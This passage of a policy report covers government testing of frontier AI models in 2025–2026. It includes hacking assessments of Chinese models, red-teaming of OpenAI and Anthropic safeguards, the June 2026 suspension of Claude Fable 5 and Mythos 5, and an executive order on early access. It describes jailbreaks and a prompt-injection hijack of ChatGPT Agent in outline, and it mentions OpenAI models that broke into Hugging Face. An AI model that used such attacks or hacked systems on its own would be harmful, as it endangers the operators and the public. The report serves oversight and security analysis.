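The administration has not publicly justified the reported ban. Khanna cites a Wall Street Journal article that linked the White House's tighter control of the centre to growing concern about national security. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks may help an attacker, which would justify leaving out those details, as UK AISI does, but hardly a ban on publishing any results.

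### Testing models without the developer's consent

The centre needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, and the developer cannot end its access or ask to see the report first. Because anyone can download open weights, testing them also avoids a security problem that the Federation of American Scientists describes for closed models. Some tests require the weights themselves, so the tester has to store them, and a government computer that holds an American company's best model is a target for foreign spies.

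The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre finished its assessment 22 days later. It compared the model with American models on the centre's own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at hacking. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but its record on safeguards and security was mixed.

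By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American models overall and four months behind in hacking. The hacking figure roughly matches the AI Security Institute's estimate, which came from different tests. Both estimates are based on the dates of public releases, but American developers often have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the developers themselves is probably longer.

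CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes tested it before the weights were out, so they presumably used it much as a paying customer would. This makes it more serious that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, since customers could have asked for the same help.

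That help was more dangerous against some targets than others. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 tasks in which it attacks flawed software. The best outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never achieved it, while the leading American models did in 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models 76.2%, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. A model can evidently earn points for partial progress, so the count of complete break-ins shows the difference more clearly than the scores do.

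The other test was The Last Ones, the easier of UK AISI's first two cyber ranges. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it initial access. The first copy of Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten. Chance could easily explain that difference, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of 0 to 20 on the 41 software tasks.

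Kimi K3 was clearly worse than the best American models at breaking into software, but possibly not much worse at moving through a poorly protected network. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in, and many organisations have such systems.

The dates of these reports are hard to reconcile with a complete ban on publishing. The software vendor Tabbit (2026) says the GLM-5.2 assessment was published on 17 July, a month after the reported order, and the Kimi K3 assessment appeared later that month. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST's list also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which appears to be another assessment.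 The centre kept publishing guidance as well. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about studies that measure how much a model helps people with harmful tasks (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

The Associated Press therefore exaggerated when it wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Probably either the order covered only American models or the administration made an exception for Chinese ones. The American public can read a government report on how well a Chinese model hacks, but has no comparable report on the American models that hacked better in the same tests. This was largely true before June as well, so the order may mostly have confirmed existing practice.

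Even the centre's reports on Chinese models have become narrower. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to study whether these models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that the latest assessments no longer included such findings, and asked Lutnick whether the centre would test for this in future.

### Proposals in Congress

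No law lists the centre's duties, so a commerce secretary can change them in a press release, as Lutnick did. By mid-2025, members of both parties had introduced bills in both chambers to write the centre into law. A newer bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, went through the House science committee in the last week of June 2026. Transformer reports that the bill would put the centre's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Some members wanted more funding, but a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that with this money the centre could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

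The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted but not introduced, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, slightly more than Britain spends, and move it out of NIST to another part of the Commerce Department. The centre would license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft has little chance of passing in this Congress, mainly because most Democrats object to how far it would override state laws, so its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

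Some lawmakers would prefer to move the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War department. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable product. The Energy Department has experience with national security and powerful computers. The smaller bill would only order a study of whether to move the centre. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

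A permanent legal basis would make it harder for an administration to close the centre and might help it recruit, but it would not oblige companies to hand over models. The Federation of American Scientists' memo goes further towards such an obligation by proposing that the White House study whether the centre needs powers to demand access to models. It also proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, $67–155 million a year, and a secure computing site that could hold companies' model weights. The site could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters. The director would have a legal right to warn the president directly. The centre would also report annually to Congress, which would give lawmakers some account of its work even if the White House stopped it from publishing.

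## Testing after release: the June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models

The British and American testing bodies cannot order a company to withdraw a model, but much of their work concerns models that people already use. Safeguard test results go out of date quickly because outsiders invent new jailbreaks, developers retrain their classifiers or loosen them when customers complain about blocked requests, and people use products in ways no tester thought of.

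### Repeated testing in 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two governments. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the US centre, then called CAISI, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two security flaws that at first looked useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testing the model alone would have missed the attack,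 because it also relied on ordinary software flaws in the rest of the product.

UK AISI worked on a different danger, biological misuse. It began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against it in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of the usual refusals, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off individual protections so the testers could examine one layer at a time. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained classifiers, changed how it enforced its rules, and closed gaps that let harmful material through unchecked.

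By the end of this work, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one triggered many warnings. OpenAI had disabled account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, before and after release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a changed prompt was getting closer to success. Anthropic individually patched some of the weaknesses they found. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company rebuilt the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking that single method.

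These details come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, and NIST says the US centre's work led to concrete improvements, but both refer readers to the companies' posts for the specifics.

UK AISI's Trends Report also found that, across the industry, jailbreaks took longer to find but no system the institute tested was immune. A government that refused to tolerate any jailbreak would therefore have had to withdraw every model on the market.

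### What testers found before the June release

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards against hacking lifted, to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through the programme.

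Fable 5's safeguards were mainly classifiers. A probe read the model's internal activity in every conversation and passed suspicious ones to a second AI model, which decided whether to block them. When the classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

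These classifiers were important because the underlying model was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. UK AISI had tested early copies of Mythos 5 without safeguards. The model completed the cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, the same number as the newer copy of Mythos Preview. On Doing Life, a similar range with some basic defences such as antivirus software, it reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, though no model had finished the range.

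Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports who attacked the hacking safeguards before release and how far they got.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some attacks of several steps, but no reliable success on complete long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each limited to one task |
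| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal one | One jailbreak that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, others on simpler tasks, none universal |
| A partner Anthropic does not name | Fable 5 | 30 published jailbreaks | No success with single requests |
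| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 |

The unnamed partner used jailbreaks that were already public, while UK AISI developed its own, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because participants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, and most were attacking a stand-in for Fable 5.

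Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI partly got through them in less time. The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' robustness. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic disclosed the institute's progress on the day of the release, so the government could learn without a leak that the safeguards were imperfect.

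It is less clear what the US government had tested. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists it among the bodies that together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. The system card's account of those tests does not name any US government body or report results from one.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly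 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

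The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. According to CyberScoop, the report alarmed the administration.

Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through others, Freifeld reported for Reuters. According to Bloomberg, the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic complained that it gave no specific details of the government's concern. Lutnick apparently named a kind of danger that export law addresses but did not explain how these two models created it.

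Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. At first it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. After reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried, even its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If this is right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence agencies would not have denied them the abilities shown in the Amazon report.

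Anthropic also showed the report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Fable had refused one request about deliberately insecure code but complied with a differently worded one, which was followed by some manual steps. She considered this "the model working as intended" because defenders need help finding and repairing flaws. She said Anthropic was not paying her.

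The comparison is strong evidence that the examples in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique was safe. A prompt that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, and Fable 5's underlying model could find much harder flaws than Haiku 4.5 could. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but does not describe trying it on harder targets. The government had reason to worry that the technique would also find hard flaws, though it never made this argument in public.

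The jailbreak also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Customers of that version already had the safeguards against hacking lifted, so they had no need for a way around Fable's. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes a claim that would explain it better: officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. But the claim came from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

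### The retest and the return

Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the government was more worried about who could use the model than about what the classifiers blocked.

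Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The figure does not show how well the classifier would stop a new technique. The classifier also makes Fable 5 block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

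The US centre tested the safeguards used before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The centre does not seem to have published its own findings, which fits the reported ban on publishing its assessments. The public therefore knows the result only from the company under test, and does not know which attacks the centre tried, how long it spent or whether any attack worked.

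As Anthropic reports it, the verdict is also awkward for the government, because the centre praised the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the government's own technical experts gave it little reason to bar the model, unless it wanted a standard that no safeguard meets. If the real concern was Chinese access to Mythos, a classifier on Fable 5 would not have resolved it.

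Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. No federal law required the government's approval, however. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

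The retest soon applied to only part of what Anthropic was selling, because in July the company released Claude Opus 5, which is less capable of hacking than Mythos 5. Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that they allow some work on flaws in source code.

### Export law as a way to recall a model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The power to send these letters comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used them to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes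 the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Lawyers doubted that the rule applied. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd that the department cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. Lutnick's order covered all foreigners, including a French engineer working at Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

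It is also debatable whether Anthropic had exported anything, because Fable 5's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and foreign users receive only the answers to their prompts. Hoefer asks whether the export would be the weights, the computation or the ability itself. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export", which helps explain the nationality rule but does not settle what Anthropic transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to models and to access to them unprecedented.

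Whatever its legal merits, the order was poorly suited to the danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the order as written left every American free to use Fable 5. It led to a recall only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company that had checked passports could have kept offering Americans the model with the same weakness.

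Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. OpenAI's experience weakens that suspicion a little, because the administration pressed OpenAI too, and the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. But that was a request made before a full launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after its full launch.

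The best argument for the order is that it was fast and reversible. Hoefer concedes that nobody can "un-export" an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. A developer can switch off a hosted model and restore it once the government admits the suspension was a mistake. Congress had also given the administration no law designed for recalling a dangerous model. But the suspension took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own software. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the suspension also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

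### Acting on a finding without an agreed procedure

By June 2026 the US government had a centre that could test models and had agreements that gave it access to them. An executive order, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, also invited companies to share new models early. But as Hoefer points out, the government had no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Without one, Amazon's researchers could not know whether their report would lead to a patch or a worldwide shutdown.

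Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government could have chosen. Under the first, which was essentially Anthropic's position, it would restrict a model only if the model adds substantially to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. The second standard is much easier to apply, because officials do not need to know what every rival model can do, but it would cover almost every frontier model. Anthropic warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company the same way.

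The companies did not agree on what counts as a jailbreak. Days after the release, SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing sensitive subjects. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, saying that a real one would have to provide meaningful help with high-risk activities.

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for such disputes, from CJS-0 (informational at most) to CJS-4 (critical). The assessor scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily someone could discover the method. The assessor may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the assessor stops there and scores it zero. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model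 to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon technique would also score zero, so a government using this scale would probably not have issued the order. Anthropic had just lost two products for more than two weeks when it drafted the scale, though that does not make the scale wrong. Scores also depend on what rivals have released, so the same jailbreak scores lower as weaker models improve, even if the total danger from all the models has grown. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, but even an agreed score would not determine when a government may recall a model.

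The settlement left that question open too. Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards, provide staff to help with testing, and notify officials of significant jailbreaks. In the letter lifting the order, Lutnick reserved the right to demand a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic's cooperation is therefore still nominally voluntary, but Lutnick can demand a licence again if he decides that either condition has been met. Anthropic wants Congress to replace this arrangement with a law. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

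The promises of early access were to the American government. UK AISI had made the most progress against Fable 5's safeguards of any outside tester whose results Anthropic published. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute therefore could not test the model while its safeguards could still be changed before launch.

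## The 2026 US executive order on early government access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government sent the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order told federal agencies to create a procedure through which companies could give the government early access to their models most capable of hacking, but it placed no obligations on the companies.

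### How the order works

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mostly concerns the government's own computer security. Section 3, which covers testing, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers.

The officials also had to set the threshold on the test above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The label depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but hacked poorly would not be covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are covered. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head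 of the federal cybersecurity agency.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to secure their systems. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

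The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, which may come weeks or months before its public release. (The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner.) Many accounts get this starting point wrong. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) counts back from public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still comply.

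Section 3 ends with a clause that bars using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on one of these, export control, when it wrote to Anthropic.

### The 90-day window in the May draft

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that voluntary review could turn into licensing. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly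 opposed parts of the draft, while OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land (2026). Days before the planned signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had instead urged him to make testing mandatory.

The order Trump signed twelve days later was almost the same as the leaked draft. The text published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* already contained the clause against licensing, word for word. The only substantive change, noted by Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30. The signed order therefore shortened the wait but gave people who feared a licensing regime no new legal protection.

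The cut also reduces the reviewers' workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if all the models were covered and each review took the full 90 days, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time. With 30-day reviews, it would be reviewing about two. But a deep assessment can take several weeks, so 30 days leave little time to fix any problems and test the model again.

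PPC Land reports another concern that the 90-day window might stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. Britain had this problem in September despite the shorter window.

### A hypothetical model, step by step

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January 2027 and wants to sell it to the public in late April. The dates here are invented, since the order sets only the 30-day maximum.

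| Date in 2027 | Step | How the developer could decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer asks the government whether the model is covered | Never ask |
| 15 February | After the classified test, the NSA director decides that it is | Ignore the label, which creates no duty |
| 1 March | The developer gives the government access | Refuse, or give fewer than 30 days |
| During March | The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as a bank and a power company | Choose partners alone, or have none |
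| 31 March | The partners get the model | Release it to everyone at once |
| 28 April | The public gets the model | Nothing to decline, since the order sets no condition |

In this example, the government has the model for 58 days before the public does. If the developer skipped the partner stage and released the model to the public on 31 March, the government would have it for 30 days before the public did.

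The order does not say what happens if testing finds a serious problem. If officials found in mid-March that the model could hack into power stations, they could ask for changes or a delay, but the developer could refuse. The developer would then have to consider what else the government might do, such as send another export control letter.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the criteria are classified. A company that never asks could therefore release a covered model without knowing it.

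Some companies have not joined the scheme. In June the White House called on Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Ropes & Gray expects refusal to become harder over time, because once most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, others tend to judge the remaining companies by its standards.

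### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI first underwent early review in late June, before the framework existed, when the White House offices run by Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that about 20 partners would get the model and that the government was approving them one by one.

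OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, but made clear that it would have preferred a different kind of release. After what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI had good reason to expect negative consequences if it refused.

The administration lifted the restrictions by 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official disputed that the government had given a "green light", on the grounds that OpenAI needed no permission. That is legally correct, but it is an odd way to describe a release in which officials had been approving individual customers.

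Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). This is better public evidence that a government review affected a release than exists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 or the Astra models. The evidence is limited because he did not describe the changes and had an obvious interest in praising officials who would review his next model. The government was stricter in this case than OpenAI's own policy, since GPT-5.6 fell short of the company's highest risk level for hacking, which Astra was the first model to reach.

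### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials presented the final version to those three and other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. More than a month later the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them, so it is less certain than the text of the order.

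These people told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source summed up the definition for Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The definition is hard to reconcile with the order, under which a model's score on a hacking test determines whether it is covered. The loose wording may only tell companies when to approach the government, with the classified threshold still determining which models are covered, or officials may have widened the category.

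The framework excludes open-weight models. This makes little practical difference for Chinese models, because their developers are unlikely to volunteer for a review by American intelligence officials. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exclusion is harder to defend for American open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some open-weight developers would welcome clarity, because they fear customers will prefer closed models with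 apparent government approval.

During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's employees. If so, the rule would address the danger of models causing harm before release, which most testing schemes don't cover. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July included one that the company had not released. The rule would also be a burden on a company that relies on its newest model for its own programming. But the phrase is second-hand and might refer to government employees.

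Officials from several offices would take part in each review. They asked companies for model versions as close to release as possible. Tests of these versions are more relevant than tests of an early copy because they resemble what attackers will eventually get, but they leave the developer less time to fix anything the reviewers find.

The final version had no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that unreleased advanced models cause, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

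Secrecy may also reduce participation. Industry sources told Semafor that companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the terms.

### One agency as rule-maker and judge

The order assigns a "determination" to the NSA director, but its wording leaves some doubt about whether this covers only the choice of threshold or also the verdict on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as covering both, and objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. If the test missed an important kind of attack, the agency that designed it would then clear models that were good at that attack.

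The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres do research for the government under long-term contracts that restrict their outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Adding an assessor would take up scarce time in a 30-day review, but the Federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can currently check why one bank gets a model early and its competitor does not.

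This would make the assessors independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and they already work for the agencies whose test they would check. They would probably be good at finding technical errors but worse at resisting an official who wanted a particular answer. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI oversight, would go further and give the job to a civilian agency. One reason is that the national security agencies are also future customers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump directed them three days after the order to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

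There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret, because its tasks may reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which methods of attack it considers most dangerous. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes the whole approach, but Londoño (2026), writing for the institute in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, agrees that the government should withhold anything that would help someone launch an attack. He sees no such reason to hide what "covered" means or what criteria the reviewers use.

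The White House has not made a security argument for hiding the framework. An official told Axios that unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The stronger argument for secrecy therefore covers the tasks, the threshold and detailed results, but not how a company applies, who reviews its model or how partners qualify. Londoño argues that unless outsiders can see those rules, they cannot tell whether a model got through on its merits or because its developer had friends in the administration. The US centre's reports might have offered some reassurance, but officials told the centre to pause them while the order was being implemented, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

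Critics disagree about whether the order is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the secret framework a "de facto licensing regime". Sanders is right about the text, which lets any developer opt out. Thierer's description fits the GPT-5.6 episode better, but that happened before the framework and would have been possible without the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had supported the May draft because they thought the likely alternative was worse: access negotiated case by case, with no stable rules. They admitted, however, that a classified test gives officials a way to favor particular developers.

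### The dispute over British access

The order does not specify whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and the people who described the framework to Axios did not know. On 25 September, it became public that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan quotes the reason given as "because they're American companies". A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gives the more practical reason that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

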